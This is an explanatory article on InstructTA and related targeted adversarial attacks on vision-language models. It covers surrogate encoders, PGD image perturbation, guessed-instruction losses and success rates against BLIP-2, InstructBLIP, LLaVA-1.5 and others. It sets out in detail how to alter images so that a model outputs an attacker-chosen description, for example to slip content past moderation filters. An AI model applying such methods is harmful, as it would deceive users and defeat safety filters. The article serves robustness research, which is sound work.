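# Instruction-tuned targeted attacks on vision-language models

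## What is a targeted adversarial attack on a vision-language model?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and answers in text. For example, a user can give it a holiday photograph and ask "What is happening here?", and it will describe the scene. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make a model give a wrong answer. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while in a targeted attack the attacker chooses the wrong answer beforehand. For example, an attacker might alter a photograph of a dog on a beach so that the model describes a table full of pastries, although people still see the dog.

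Researchers first studied such images on classifiers, programs that sort pictures into a fixed list of categories. VLMs contain similar image-processing parts, and the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) attributes part of the VLMs' weakness to them. The attacks are most worrying when a decision depends on the model's description. *InstructTA* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical examples of an altered medical scan that produces a false report and a harmful picture that a moderation filter lets through.

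### From pixels to an answer

Most VLMs in this literature have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into features, which are long lists of numbers that capture what the image contains. A connector converts the features into a form the language model accepts, and the language model writes the answer.

Take the beach photograph and follow it through LLaVA, an open model that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built from existing components. Its encoder, a version of CLIP named ViT-L/14, cuts the picture into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and outputs one vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each square. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 256 such squares. The connector is a plain projection layer, which multiplies every vector by the same matrix $W$:

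$$H = W \cdot Z$$

Here $Z$ holds the encoder's vectors and $H$ the projected ones. The vectors in $H$ have the same length as the language model's word vectors, so the model can process them as if they were words. The question is also converted into vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word). The language model generates its answer token by token from the combined sequence of image and question vectors. LLaVA-1.5, the successor, replaces the single matrix with a small two-layer network, as *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes, but the path from input to answer is otherwise the same.

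In this design, the image features $H$ do not depend on the question. They are the same whether the user asks about the dog or the weather, and only the language model combines them with the question.

*BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a more selective connector, the Querying Transformer or Q-Former. It has 32 queries, each a vector of 768 numbers learned in training. Cross-attention layers compare each query with all the image features and return a mix of those features, weighted towards the closest matches. Self-attention layers let the queries exchange information. The output is always 32 vectors, whatever the size of the image. For ViT-L/14, the paper gives the input as 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers (one for each of the 256 image squares and one for the whole image), so the Q-Former reduces 263,168 numbers to 24,576, less than a tenth. A final linear layer converts the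 32 vectors to the size of the language model's word vectors, and the model places them before the text.

BLIP-2 produces the same 32 vectors for an image whatever the question is. *InstructBLIP* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023) changed this by feeding the instruction (the question or command that comes with the image) into the Q-Former as well as the language model. The queries mix with the instruction's tokens in the self-attention layers, so they contain information about the question when they attend to the image features, and they extract different information for different questions. The resulting 32 vectors, called instruction-aware features, therefore differ when the same photograph comes with a different question.

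When Dai and colleagues trained versions of their model without this change, accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions with pictures, fell from 70.4% to 63.4% with one language model (FlanT5-XL). With another (Vicuna-7B), accuracy on iVQA, a set of questions about videos, fell from 52.2% to 36.8%. The change also complicates an attack, because anyone who tunes a picture against such a connector must supply a question without knowing the real one. InstructTA uses a guessed question instead.

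*LLaVA Steering* (2024) reports that the BLIP, Qwen-VL and InternVL model families had largely moved from Q-Formers to other connectors because Q-Formers trained inefficiently and lost visual meaning. Attack results on Q-Former models therefore apply most directly to the 2023 generation of models.

### Instruction tuning, and what it leaves alone

Instruction tuning normally means taking a model that already handles language and training it further on instructions paired with good answers, until it can also follow new instructions. Liu and colleagues collected 158,000 samples for this, and had GPT-4 write much of the material from captions and object positions without showing it the images. Dai and colleagues converted 26 public datasets, wrote 10 to 15 phrasings of the instruction for each task, trained on 13 of the datasets and kept the other 13 for testing. Wang and colleagues instead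 use the term to mean tuning the pixels of one image over several phrasings of a question, while leaving every model's weights unchanged.

Instruction tuning can leave a VLM's vision encoder unchanged, which matters here as much as what the tuning changes. Liu and colleagues kept the encoder's weights fixed throughout, and Dai and colleagues trained only the Q-Former. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of VLMs, describes the BLIP-2 template as "frozen backbones plus a trainable bridge transformer". Building a VLM this way takes relatively little compute, and it means that the encoder in the finished model can have exactly the same weights as one that anyone can download.

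### The space that CLIP learned

That downloadable encoder is often CLIP's. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, and both end in vectors of the same length, so that a picture and a sentence become points in one shared space. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two such vectors point the same way:

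$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It does not depend on the vectors' lengths. For $(3,4)$ and $(4,3)$, it is $24/25 = 0.96$.

In training, CLIP received a batch of $N$ pairs at a time. Of the $N^2$ possible combinations of an image with a text, $N$ were real and $N^2-N$ false, and training raised the cosine of the real ones while lowering that of the false ones. With $s_{ij}$ for the cosine between image $i$ and text $j$, and $\tau$ for a learned number that sets how sharply differences count, the loss is

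$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ki}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first term rewards matching each image to the right text, and the second rewards matching each text to the right image. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, each giving about a billion image-text combinations.

Pictures that would get similar captions also end up near each other, as the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains. So an attacker who wants a model to interpret an image as a table of pastries can move the image closer to either a sentence describing one or another picture of pastries. CLIP gives the distance to either target as a single number, and the attacker can use calculus to find how each pixel affects that number.

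However, cosine similarities from CLIP depend on the kinds of items being compared. *LaT* (2022), a study of matching videos to text, found that in CLIP's space an image and its matching text score well below two unrelated items of the same kind. The same score can therefore mean a good match between an image and a caption but a poor one between two captions. The features a VLM uses also differ slightly from those in CLIP's shared space. Li and colleagues removed the encoder's last layer and used the output of the layer before it. Changing an image to move its embedding in the shared space therefore involves nearly all the layers the VLM relies on, but does not act directly on the features that the connector receives.

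### What the attacker knows

The victim is the model the attacker wants to mislead. Researchers classify attacks by how much of the victim the attacker can inspect. With white-box access, the attacker can inspect the whole model, including its weights, and compute exactly how each pixel affects the output. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read answers. Gray-box access lies between the two. In the setting that Wang and colleagues study, the attacker knows the victim's vision encoder and roughly what the victim is used for, such as reading CT scans, but doesn't know its language model or the instructions it receives.

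They defend this as realistic because companies often name the encoder in technical reports and keep the rest private. Their example is FireLLaVA, a commercial model that combines a standard CLIP encoder with a customised language model. This is a good argument for products built from public parts, but it doesn't apply when the maker also keeps the encoder secret.

An attacker without full access to the victim model computes the image on a surrogate, a model that runs on the attacker's own machine, and then submits it to the victim. The image transfers if it also works on the victim. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) established this approach for VLMs by computing targeted images on CLIP and BLIP and testing them on MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and other models.

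Jain and colleagues characterise 65 works on attacks and vulnerabilities. Of these, 36 assume black-box access, 16 white-box and 4 gray-box, while the remaining 9 mix several assumptions. The boundaries between these categories are loose, and the survey lists the 2023 study of CLIP and BLIP surrogates under both gray-box and black-box. This is reasonable because an attacker who correctly guesses that a victim model uses CLIP is in much the same position as one who was told.

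### The objective, the budget and one step

Wang and colleagues write the attacker's aim as

$$\max_{x'} \; S\big(F(x', p),\, y_t\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The original image is $x$ and the altered one is $x'$. The victim model $F$ answers the instruction $p$ about $x'$, and $S$ measures how close in meaning that answer is to the target text $y_t$. An untargeted attacker instead maximises the distance from the true answer.

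The condition on the right is the perturbation budget. The symbol $\lVert\cdot\rVert_\infty$ means the largest change to any single pixel value, so no value may change by more than $\epsilon$ on the scale from 0 to 255. At $\epsilon = 8$, a value of 120 may end up anywhere between 112 and 128, which is about 3% of the scale in either direction. The budget doesn't limit how many values change, so all 150,528 values in a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels may change at once. Wang and colleagues chose 8 because they could see the changes with the naked eye at 16.

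In the gray-box setting the attacker cannot evaluate $S(F(x',p),y_t)$, because both $p$ and most of $F$ are unknown. The practical course is to choose a loss $\mathcal{L}$ that the surrogate can compute, for instance the distance between the features of $x'$ and those of a picture of the target, and to lower that. The standard tool is projected gradient descent (PGD), for which the usual reference is *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Each step is

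$$x' \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{\epsilon}\big(x' - \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x'}\mathcal{L})\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_{x'}\mathcal{L}$ gives how much a small increase in each pixel value would raise or lower the loss. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so every pixel value with a non-zero gradient moves by the full step size $\eta$, however little it affects the loss. PGD then clips any value outside the permitted range to the nearest limit.

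Suppose the pixel with value 120 has a gradient of +0.003. Raising it would raise the loss, so with $\eta = 1$ the step lowers it to 119. That is within the range, so clipping doesn't change it. If the pixel is at 112 some steps later and the gradient is still positive, the next step lowers it to 111 and clipping returns it to 112. The table shows two more cases.

| Original value | Value before the step | Sign of gradient | After the step | After clipping |
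|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 120 | + | 119 | 119 |
| 120 | 112 | + | 111 | 112 |
| 120 | 127 | − | 128 | 128 |
| 3 | 0 | + | −1 | 0 |

In the last row, the limit comes from the image format, since pixel values can't go below 0. Wang and colleagues run 100 steps of size 1. A pixel can reach the edge of its range in eight steps, and during the remaining steps its value can move back as neighbouring pixels change.

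### Why a sentence is harder to target than a label

A classifier with 1,000 categories gives 1,000 scores, and a targeted attacker has to make one of them the largest. Success is then a plain yes or no. A VLM's answer is a chain of tokens, and the probability of a particular answer is a product, which Liu and colleagues write as

$$p(a \mid \text{image}, \text{instruction}) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(a_i \mid \text{image}, \text{instruction}, a_{<i})$$

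where $a_{<i}$ stands for the tokens already written. Suppose an attack is strong enough to give each token of a 20-token sentence a probability of 0.9. The whole sentence still has a probability of only $0.9^{20}$, about 12%. One early token that goes astray also changes the conditions for all that follow.

Most attackers try to match the meaning of the target text rather than its exact wording. More answers can then count as success, but someone has to decide which ones do. In one case from Wang and colleagues, the target text described two giraffes with a man and a woman, and the attacked model mentioned giraffes but not both people. A classifier's output cannot be partly right in this way. The instruction also makes the attack harder, because an image tuned to elicit a description of a scene may have little effect when the user asks how many people are in it.

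The difference depends on how people use the model as much as on the model itself. For multiple-choice tests, Dai and colleagues restricted InstructBLIP to a list of candidate answers and took the most probable one, which makes a VLM close to a classifier again. When the model answers freely, the gap between targeted and untargeted attacks is wide. *Chain of Attack* (2024), which tested transferred images on victim models of several sizes, found it much easier to make large VLMs give an unrelated answer than the chosen one.

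## How does an instruction-tuned attack compute its image?

An attacker who cannot run the whole victim model has to optimise something simpler, and the choice of what to optimise largely determines whether the image transfers. InstructTA's loss has two terms. One comes from an earlier attack that compares images and texts without using a question, and the other depends on a guessed question. Yunqing Zhao, Tianyu Pang and colleagues described the earlier attack, which later papers often call AttackVLM, in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*.

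### Matching features without a question

Take again the photograph $x$ of a dog on a beach, and let the target text $y_t$ be "a table full of pastries". CLIP's image encoder $f$ and text encoder $g$ each produce a vector, here scaled to length 1, so the dot product of two vectors equals their cosine similarity. The most direct objective, matching image features to text features (MF-it), is

$$\max_{x'} \; f(x')^\top g(y_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

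PGD then adjusts the pixels to bring the altered photograph as close to the sentence about pastries as the budget permits. Zhao and colleagues report that this works well on the surrogate but transfers poorly to other models. The gap between images and texts in CLIP's space is a likely explanation. A real photograph of pastries has only a moderate cosine with its own caption, so an altered image with a higher score has probably moved to a region where no natural photograph lies. A different encoder may encode such an image differently.

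The second objective avoids the gap by comparing two images (MF-ii). A text-to-image model $h$, such as Stable Diffusion, first draws a picture of the target text, and PGD then moves the photograph's features towards those of the drawing:

$$\max_{x'} \; f(x')^\top f(h(y_t))$$

The perturbation budget is the same as before. These images transferred better in tests by Zhao and colleagues, but the quality of the target pictures limited the results. If the target picture shows a bare table, the attack moves the photograph towards a bare table.

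Neither objective requires any contact with the victim. The third, matching text to text (MF-tt), uses the victim's own answers. The attacker sends the altered image to the victim $F$ with a question $p$, encodes the answer with $g$, and scores its similarity to the target text:

$$s(x') = g\big(F(x',p)\big)^\top g(y_t)$$

Without the victim's weights, the attacker cannot compute how each pixel affects this score and has to estimate it from trials. Zhao and colleagues add $N$ random noise patterns $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_N$ to the image, each scaled by a small number $\sigma$, and compare the answers:

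$$\nabla s(x') \approx \frac{1}{N\sigma}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[s(x'+\sigma\delta_n)-s(x')\big]\,\delta_n$$

Suppose the current answer scores 0.40, and one noise pattern raises the score to 0.43 while another lowers it to 0.38. The sum then weights the first pattern by 0.03 and the second by −0.02, and the next step moves the image accordingly. With 100 patterns, each step requires 101 answers from the victim model.

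Zhao and colleagues got the best results by combining two of the objectives. They first computed an image with MF-ii on the surrogate and then refined it with MF-tt on the victim. In their example, the original is a painting of a cat and the target text is "A sea otter with a pearl earring." After the attack, the victim described a painting of a sea otter in a colourful hoodie, which matched the target animal but left out the earring.

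The order matters because a VLM's answers change in jumps. Adding slight noise to an unaltered photograph of a dog will usually produce another sentence about a dog, and if all the scores are nearly equal, the estimate contains almost no information. This probably explains why Wang and colleagues found that MF-tt alone gave results barely different from those of unaltered images. An MF-ii image is a better starting point for the search because some of the answers may already mention part of the target.

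Zhao and colleagues also examined how a model processes the altered image, using Grad-CAM, which marks the areas of an image that contribute most to a match with a given text. For an unaltered photograph of a teddy bear on a street, a question about the bear produced a sensible map. After an attack that targeted a picture of a bird in the snow, the same question no longer produced a sensible map, but a sentence about the bird produced a map similar to the target picture's. This is one chosen example, but it fits the idea that the alteration transfers the target's features as well as disrupting the original ones.

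### Why the question matters

MF-it and MF-ii contain no question at all. For a victim like InstructBLIP this omits part of the computation, because its Q-Former reads the question before it passes anything to the language model. *Semantically Grounded QFormer for Efficient Vision Language Understanding* (2023) gives a compact notation for this connector:

$$t_{qv} = Q\big(t_q,\, p,\, v(x)\big)$$

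Here $v(x)$ stands for the vision encoder's features, $t_q$ for the learned queries and $p$ for the instruction. The result $t_{qv}$ is the set of vectors that the language model receives after a linear projection.

The image enters this formula only through $v(x)$. If the altered photograph's encoder features exactly matched the target picture's, the connector's output would be the same for both images on every question, and the attacker could ignore $p$. But small changes to the pixels rarely achieve an exact match, and the effect of the remaining error on the answer depends on which features the connector selects for the question.

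Suppose for simplicity that the encoder outputs only two numbers, one for the setting and one for the number of people. One altered image misses the target by 0.6 on the setting and 0.2 on the people, and another misses by 0.2 and 0.7. The squared errors total 0.40 for the first image and 0.53 for the second, so the first scores better under an objective that ignores the question. If the user asks where the scene takes place, and the connector passes on only the setting, the squared errors become 0.36 and 0.04, and the second image is much closer to the target.

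MF-it and MF-ii also compare only one vector per image, a summary of the whole picture, whereas the Q-Former receives a separate vector for each square of the image. Two images can have similar summary vectors and still differ in a corner that a particular question is about.

The question-specific part of the features appears to help the model. When Dai and colleagues removed it from a version of InstructBLIP, the average score on the datasets used in training fell from 94.1 to 89.8, and scores on unfamiliar datasets also fell. An attacker therefore has a reason to target these features in models that depend on them. That reason is weaker for BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, whose connectors do not use the question. Their language models still have to select what is relevant to the question from the fixed image features, but InstructTA does not reproduce that part of the victim model.

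### A picture and ten questions from one sentence

InstructTA is a gray-box attack, so the attacker knows the victim's vision encoder and can build a local surrogate around it. In *PA-Attack*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026) also base their attack on the vision encoder because it is standardised and many VLMs share it.

The attacker starts with only the target text $y_t$, such as "a table full of pastries", and must derive a picture and a question from it. Stable Diffusion generates the picture, $x_t = h(y_t)$. The attack uses a picture as the surrogate's target because the surrogate outputs only visual features and cannot turn a sentence into a comparable vector.

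The text-to-image step can introduce errors that the rest of the method cannot detect. When prompted for two giraffes with a man and a woman, Stable Diffusion drew three giraffes and one man but no woman, so the attack optimised the image towards the wrong scene. Wang and colleagues expect more such errors with exact counts and several subjects, and suggest using a stronger text-to-image model.

To infer the question, the attacker gives GPT-4 the target text and asks which question or prompt that text answers. The guess can be close to the actual instruction. In one published example, GPT-4 inferred "Can you describe the scene depicted in the photograph?", while the instruction in the test was "Explain the visual content of the image in great detail." Both are requests to describe the image, though the second invites a longer answer.

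GPT-4 then rewrites the inferred question in nine other ways, giving ten instructions by default. An earlier version of the method had ChatGPT write two new paraphrases at every optimisation step, or 200 over the usual 100 steps. The current version prepares the instructions in advance, so each target text takes only two calls to GPT-4, one for the question and one for its paraphrases.

Wang and colleagues checked the guesses by encoding the instructions with CLIP's text encoders and measuring their similarity. Inferred questions scored 0.829 on average against the real ones and 0.943 against their own paraphrases. In the main tests, descriptions of unaltered images scored between 0.30 and 0.37 against the unrelated target texts. The guesses were therefore fairly good, but any two requests to describe a picture share much of their wording and would probably score well above 0.37, so this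 comparison makes the guesses look somewhat better than they are.

Similarity scores on such requests also don't show how well the guess works for questions about details of the user's picture. GPT-4 infers the question from a sentence about pastries, but the user sees a dog on a beach. A general request for a description suits both pictures, but nobody would infer a question about the dog's breed from that sentence.

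### The surrogate and its loss

The surrogate $M$ consists of a vision encoder and a Q-Former, which Wang and colleagues take from InstructBLIP. The encoder is ViT-G/14 from EVA-CLIP, an open family of CLIP-style models. In the notation above, the surrogate computes

$$M(x,p) = Q\big(t_q,\,p,\,v(x)\big)$$

The attacker's surrogate model has no language model, which saves memory and fits the assumption that the attacker doesn't know which language model the victim uses. Wang and colleagues ran all their tests on one graphics card with 48 GB of memory.

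The choice of surrogate makes some victims easier to model than others. BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 all use ViT-G/14, so the surrogate shares their encoder, as the gray-box setting requires. But when the victim is InstructBLIP, the surrogate also has the same kind of Q-Former, with the same training. This gives the attacker a good model of the connector too, which the gray-box setting doesn't allow. The connectors in BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 are also fairly closely related to the surrogate's, since MiniGPT-4 uses BLIP-2's Q-Former and Dai and colleagues trained InstructBLIP starting from BLIP-2's weights. A victim with an unrelated connector is a stricter test of how well the attack works when the attacker knows only the encoder.

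With one guessed question $p'$, the attack minimises the squared distance between the surrogate's features for the altered photograph and those for the target picture:

$$\min_{x'} \; \lVert M(x',p') - M(x_t,p') \rVert_2^2$$

This is closely related to MF-ii. For two vectors $u$ and $v$ of length 1,

$$\lVert u-v\rVert_2^2 = 2 - 2\,u^\top v$$

so a smaller squared distance means a larger cosine similarity. The equation for InstructTA doesn't scale the features to length 1, so the vectors' lengths count as well as their directions. The main change, though, is that the compared features now come from behind a connector that has read a question.

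In early trials, Wang and colleagues found that images computed with one question often transferred less well to the many other questions a victim might receive. They therefore replaced the single question with an average over the paraphrases:

$$\mathcal{J}_{ins} = \mathbb{E}_{p_i,\,p_j}\,\lVert M(x',p_i) - M(x_t,p_j)\rVert_2^2$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over $p_i$ and $p_j$, which the algorithm draws independently at random from the set of instructions. The surrogate processes the altered photograph with $p_i$ and the target picture with $p_j$. At a given step, $p_i$ may be "What does the picture show?" and $p_j$ may be "Please describe this scene."

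### What averaging over instructions does

Most simply, averaging over questions prevents one favourable question from deciding the result. Suppose PGD could arrive at either of two altered images and there are only two questions. For simplicity, assume the target picture's features are the same under both questions. The table gives each image's distance from the target, in the units of the loss.

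| | First question | Second question | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Image B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

An attacker who tunes on the first question alone selects image A, which nearly matches the target on that question but misses it by a wide margin when the wording changes. Averaging the distances for the two questions selects image B instead. But averaging can still favour an image with a worse worst case. A third image with distances of 0 and 0.5 would average 0.25 and replace B, even though it does worse on the second question. Minimising the largest distance, as in attacks that search for worst-case instructions, would keep B.

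The independent draws have another effect, which follows from the equation by a short derivation that Wang and colleagues do not give. Write $U = M(x',p_i)$ for the altered photograph's features and $V = M(x_t,p_j)$ for the target picture's. Let $\bar U$ and $\bar V$ be their averages over the set of instructions. The difference between the two feature vectors splits into three parts:

$$U - V = (\bar U - \bar V) + (U-\bar U) - (V-\bar V)$$

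Squaring the right-hand side gives the squared length of each part, plus cross terms between them. The cross terms that contain $\bar U-\bar V$ average to zero, because deviations from an average cancel out. The remaining cross term multiplies the photograph's deviation by the target picture's deviation. It also averages to zero, because the draw of $p_i$ gives no information about the draw of $p_j$. This leaves

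$$\mathcal{J}_{ins} = \lVert \bar U - \bar V\rVert_2^2 \;+\; \mathbb{E}\lVert U-\bar U\rVert_2^2 \;+\; \mathbb{E}\lVert V-\bar V\rVert_2^2$$

The loss is thus the squared distance between the mean features, plus two variances. The last term, the variance of the target picture's features, depends only on the target picture and the instructions, so it does not affect the optimisation. PGD can lower the loss by moving the photograph's mean features towards those of the target picture, or by making the photograph's features vary less from one instruction to the next.

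The second route is useful to an attacker who doesn't know the question. If the photograph's features hardly depend on the wording, a wrong guess about the wording has little effect on the attack. The drawback is that the photograph then differs from a real picture of pastries, whose features under an instruction-aware connector should change with the question so that the language model gets the information it needs to answer.

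An example with two questions and one feature shows the conflict. Suppose the target picture's feature is 2 under one question and 4 under the other, so its mean is 3 and its variance is 1. A perfect copy would also produce 2 and 4. If the question for each image is drawn independently, the four equally likely combinations give squared differences of 0, 4, 4 and 0, for an average loss of 2. An image that produces 3 under both questions always has a squared difference of 1, so its average loss is 1.

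| Features of the altered image | Loss with independent draws | Loss with the same question for both images |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 (a perfect copy) | 2 | 0 |
| 3 and 3 (no response to the question) | 1 | 1 |

The loss is therefore lower for an image whose features don't depend on the question than for one that exactly imitates the target picture. If the algorithm used the same instruction for both images at each step, an exact imitation would have a loss of zero. This difference hardly matters when the instructions are paraphrases of one request, since a single description of the pastries answers them all. It would matter more if the set mixed requests that need different answers, such as one for a description and one for a count of the plates. Drawing the two instructions independently would then favour a compromise between features that should stay distinct.

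The strength of the effect depends on how much the features vary across the ten instructions. The paraphrases are very similar, so the variance may be small from the start, leaving little for PGD to reduce. This would fit the experiments, in which additional paraphrases raised the success rate only slightly. The derivation also does not cover questions outside the set. Features that remain stable across ten requests for a description may still change a lot when someone asks about the dog's breed.

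At each step, the algorithm draws one pair of instructions and moves every pixel according to the sign of that pair's gradient, so it doesn't follow the average loss exactly. Suppose that for some pixel, nine out of ten pairs have a gradient of −0.001 and the tenth has one of +0.02. The average is +0.0011, so a step on the average loss would lower the pixel value, but with single draws, nine steps out of ten raise it. Many weak gradients can thus outweigh one strong gradient, and the final image need not be the one with the lowest average loss. The sampling is also sparse, since ten instructions form 100 ordered pairs and a run of 100 steps draws each pair only about once on average.

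### The text term and the loop

The complete loss combines the instruction-aware distance with MF-it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{J}_{ins} - \mathcal{J}_{mf}, \qquad \mathcal{J}_{mf} = f(x')^\top g(y_t)$$

The minus sign is needed because a good image has a small distance and a large similarity. The earlier version of the method could use either MF-it or MF-ii for the second term, and the current version uses MF-it. Wang and colleagues describe the two terms as complementary because one covers global features and the other covers features that depend on the instruction.

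The text term may also compensate for a poor target picture. When Stable Diffusion left the woman out of the giraffe scene, she was missing from $M(x_t,p_j)$ but was still in the sentence that $g$ encodes. The attack still failed in that case.

The two terms can use different encoders. Against CogVLM, LLaVA-1.5 and Otter, which don't use ViT-G/14, Wang and colleagues kept the same surrogate for $\mathcal{J}_{ins}$ and used the victim's own encoder only in $\mathcal{J}_{mf}$. The image then has to work on both encoders. This may help, even though a change that moves one encoder's features towards the target might not move the other's, because a change that works on both is less likely to depend on a quirk of either. Adversarial images are often computed on several models for this reason.

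The equation has no weight to balance the two terms, so their relative influence depends on the size of their gradients. Suppose that at some pixel $\mathcal{J}_{ins}$ has a gradient of +0.004 and the text term, $-\mathcal{J}_{mf}$, has one of −0.001. The sum is +0.003, so PGD lowers the pixel by a full step, just as it would without the text term. If the text term's gradient were −0.005, the sum would be −0.001 and PGD would raise the pixel by a full step. When the two gradients have opposite signs, the one larger in magnitude determines the direction, and PGD takes a full step however small the difference in magnitude.

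The attack starts by running Stable Diffusion once to draw the target picture and GPT-4 once to write the ten instructions. The altered image starts as an exact copy of the original photograph. At each step, the algorithm draws two instructions, computes both sets of features and the text similarity, and traces the loss back through the Q-Former and the vision encoder to every pixel. PGD then adjusts and clips the pixel values. After 100 steps, the attacker has an image to send to the victim. The algorithm doesn't trace the loss back through GPT-4 or Stable Diffusion, so the attacker needs only their outputs.

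The attacker does not query the victim in any of these steps, so the model's provider sees nothing until the finished image arrives. In MF-tt, by contrast, every step needs many answers from the victim. The drawback of the instruction-tuned attack is that the attacker gets no feedback. If the guessed question is misleading or the target picture is wrong, the loss on the surrogate can still fall steadily while the optimization leads to a useless image.

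A larger budget would let PGD reduce the loss further, but it would also make the changes to the image visible. Zhao and colleagues measured this for their own attack with LPIPS, a learned score of how different two pictures look to people, where 0 means no difference. In their example, the score was 0.019 at a budget of 4, 0.054 at 8 and 0.116 at 16. Doubling the budget from 4 to 8 therefore nearly tripled the score, while doubling it again to 16 roughly doubled the score.

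### Three meanings of "instruction-tuned"

The word "instruction" is relevant to InstructTA ("instruction-tuned targeted attack") in three ways, only one of which involves training a model. The method does not train a model to produce attacks, although its name can suggest this.

The surrogate's Q-Former is instruction-tuned in the usual sense. Dai and colleagues trained it to build a better general-purpose VLM, running at most 60,000 steps within a day and a half on 16 processors. The attacker downloads the trained Q-Former and uses it unchanged, because its features vary with the question.

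GPT-4 supplies instructions for the attack by inferring a question from the target text and rewriting it. These are ordinary writing tasks that need no special version of the model. A person could write the ten questions instead without changing the equations.

The attack is called instruction-tuned because it tunes an image over a varied set of instructions. Like ordinary instruction tuning, it uses gradients, but it adjusts the image's pixels instead of the model's weights. The victim model therefore doesn't change, and its answers about every other image stay the same.

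The tuning result also applies only to one photograph and one target text. If the attacker wants the beach scene to become a railway station instead, Stable Diffusion has to draw a new picture, GPT-4 has to write new questions, and PGD has to run for another 100 steps. Trained generators, which do learn to produce adversarial images, aim to avoid repeating this work.

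## What did the InstructTA experiments show?

Wang and colleagues published the first version of the InstructTA paper in December 2023 and revised it in 2024. The current version dates from 2025 or later, since it discusses M-Attack, a transfer attack from 2025. In the first version, they tested three victim models, with success rates of 65.2% on BLIP-2 and 36.3% on MiniGPT-4. In the current version, they test six, and the rates for those two are lower, at 51.9% and 16.4%.

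New target texts may explain part of the drop. The 2023 version took its target texts from LLaVA-Instruct-150K, the instruction data that Liu and colleagues built for LLaVA, while the later version used new ones written by GPT-4V, the GPT-4 model that accepts images. The paraphrasing procedure also changed, so the drop has no single clear cause. InstructTA beat the attacks it was compared with in both versions, and comparisons within one version are safer than comparisons between versions or papers. For instance, *SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports a targeted success rate for M-Attack of 4.4% on one victim model and 23.1% on another.

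### How the tests worked

The original pictures are 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. To get a target text for each one, Wang and colleagues took another 1,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and randomly paired each with one of 11 instructions. GPT-4V answered each instruction about its COCO photograph, and the answers became the target texts.

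The attack receives the target text but not the COCO photograph or the instruction. It runs for 100 steps with a perturbation budget of 8. The victim model then gets the altered photograph with the real instruction, and GPT-4 judges whether its answer and the target text describe the same things. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of the 1,000 images for which GPT-4 finds a match.

The judge rarely counts an attack as successful when it had no effect. In one test on BLIP-2, it counted 2 of 1,000 unaltered photographs as successes, so even a count of 18 is well above the baseline.

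A more serious concern is that the test depends heavily on GPT-4. The same family of models writes the target texts, guesses the question, paraphrases the guess and judges the result. Each target text is also a natural answer to the question the victim model receives, which makes that question easier to guess. A real attacker would choose the target text for their own purposes and could not control what the user asks.

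### Six victims

The table gives successes per 1,000 images for InstructTA and for the best of the attacks that Wang and colleagues compared it with.

| Victim | Has the surrogate's encoder (ViT-G/14) | InstructTA | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | yes | 519 | 414 |
| InstructBLIP | yes | 300 | 233 |
| MiniGPT-4 | yes | 164 | 128 |
| CogVLM | no | 103 | 71 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | no | 41 | 18 |
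| Otter | no | 37 | 18 |

InstructTA has the most successful attacks on every victim model. It averages 328 successes on the three models that share the surrogate's encoder, but only 60 on the three that don't. On LLaVA-1.5 and Otter, about 96% of its images fail.

The 2023 version isolates the encoder's effect better by running the same attacks on the same victim models and changing only the encoder. With CLIP's ViT-B/32, which none of the victims used, the image-to-text attack MF-it and the image-to-image attack MF-ii had almost no effect. With the victims' own encoder, both attacks succeeded on about a quarter of the images.

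| Victim (2023 version) | MF-it, ViT-B/32 | MF-it, victim's encoder | MF-ii, ViT-B/32 | MF-ii, victim's encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 0 | 292 | 0 | 259 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0 | 259 | 2 | 247 |

But the mismatched surrogate can't be the whole reason for the low counts on CogVLM, LLaVA-1.5 and Otter. The best baseline has no instruction-aware surrogate, and its average also fell, from 258 to 36. These three models may be harder to attack. A similar order appears in *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (2025), where MF-it did best on BLIP-2, then InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, although that test used specific questions about the image.

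InstructTA's relative advantage was larger on the mismatched victims. It had 69% more successes than the best baseline there (181 against 107), compared with 27% more on the models with a shared encoder. The 69% figure is rough because the counts are small, but it suggests that a second encoder in the loss helps a little even when it doesn't match the victim's.

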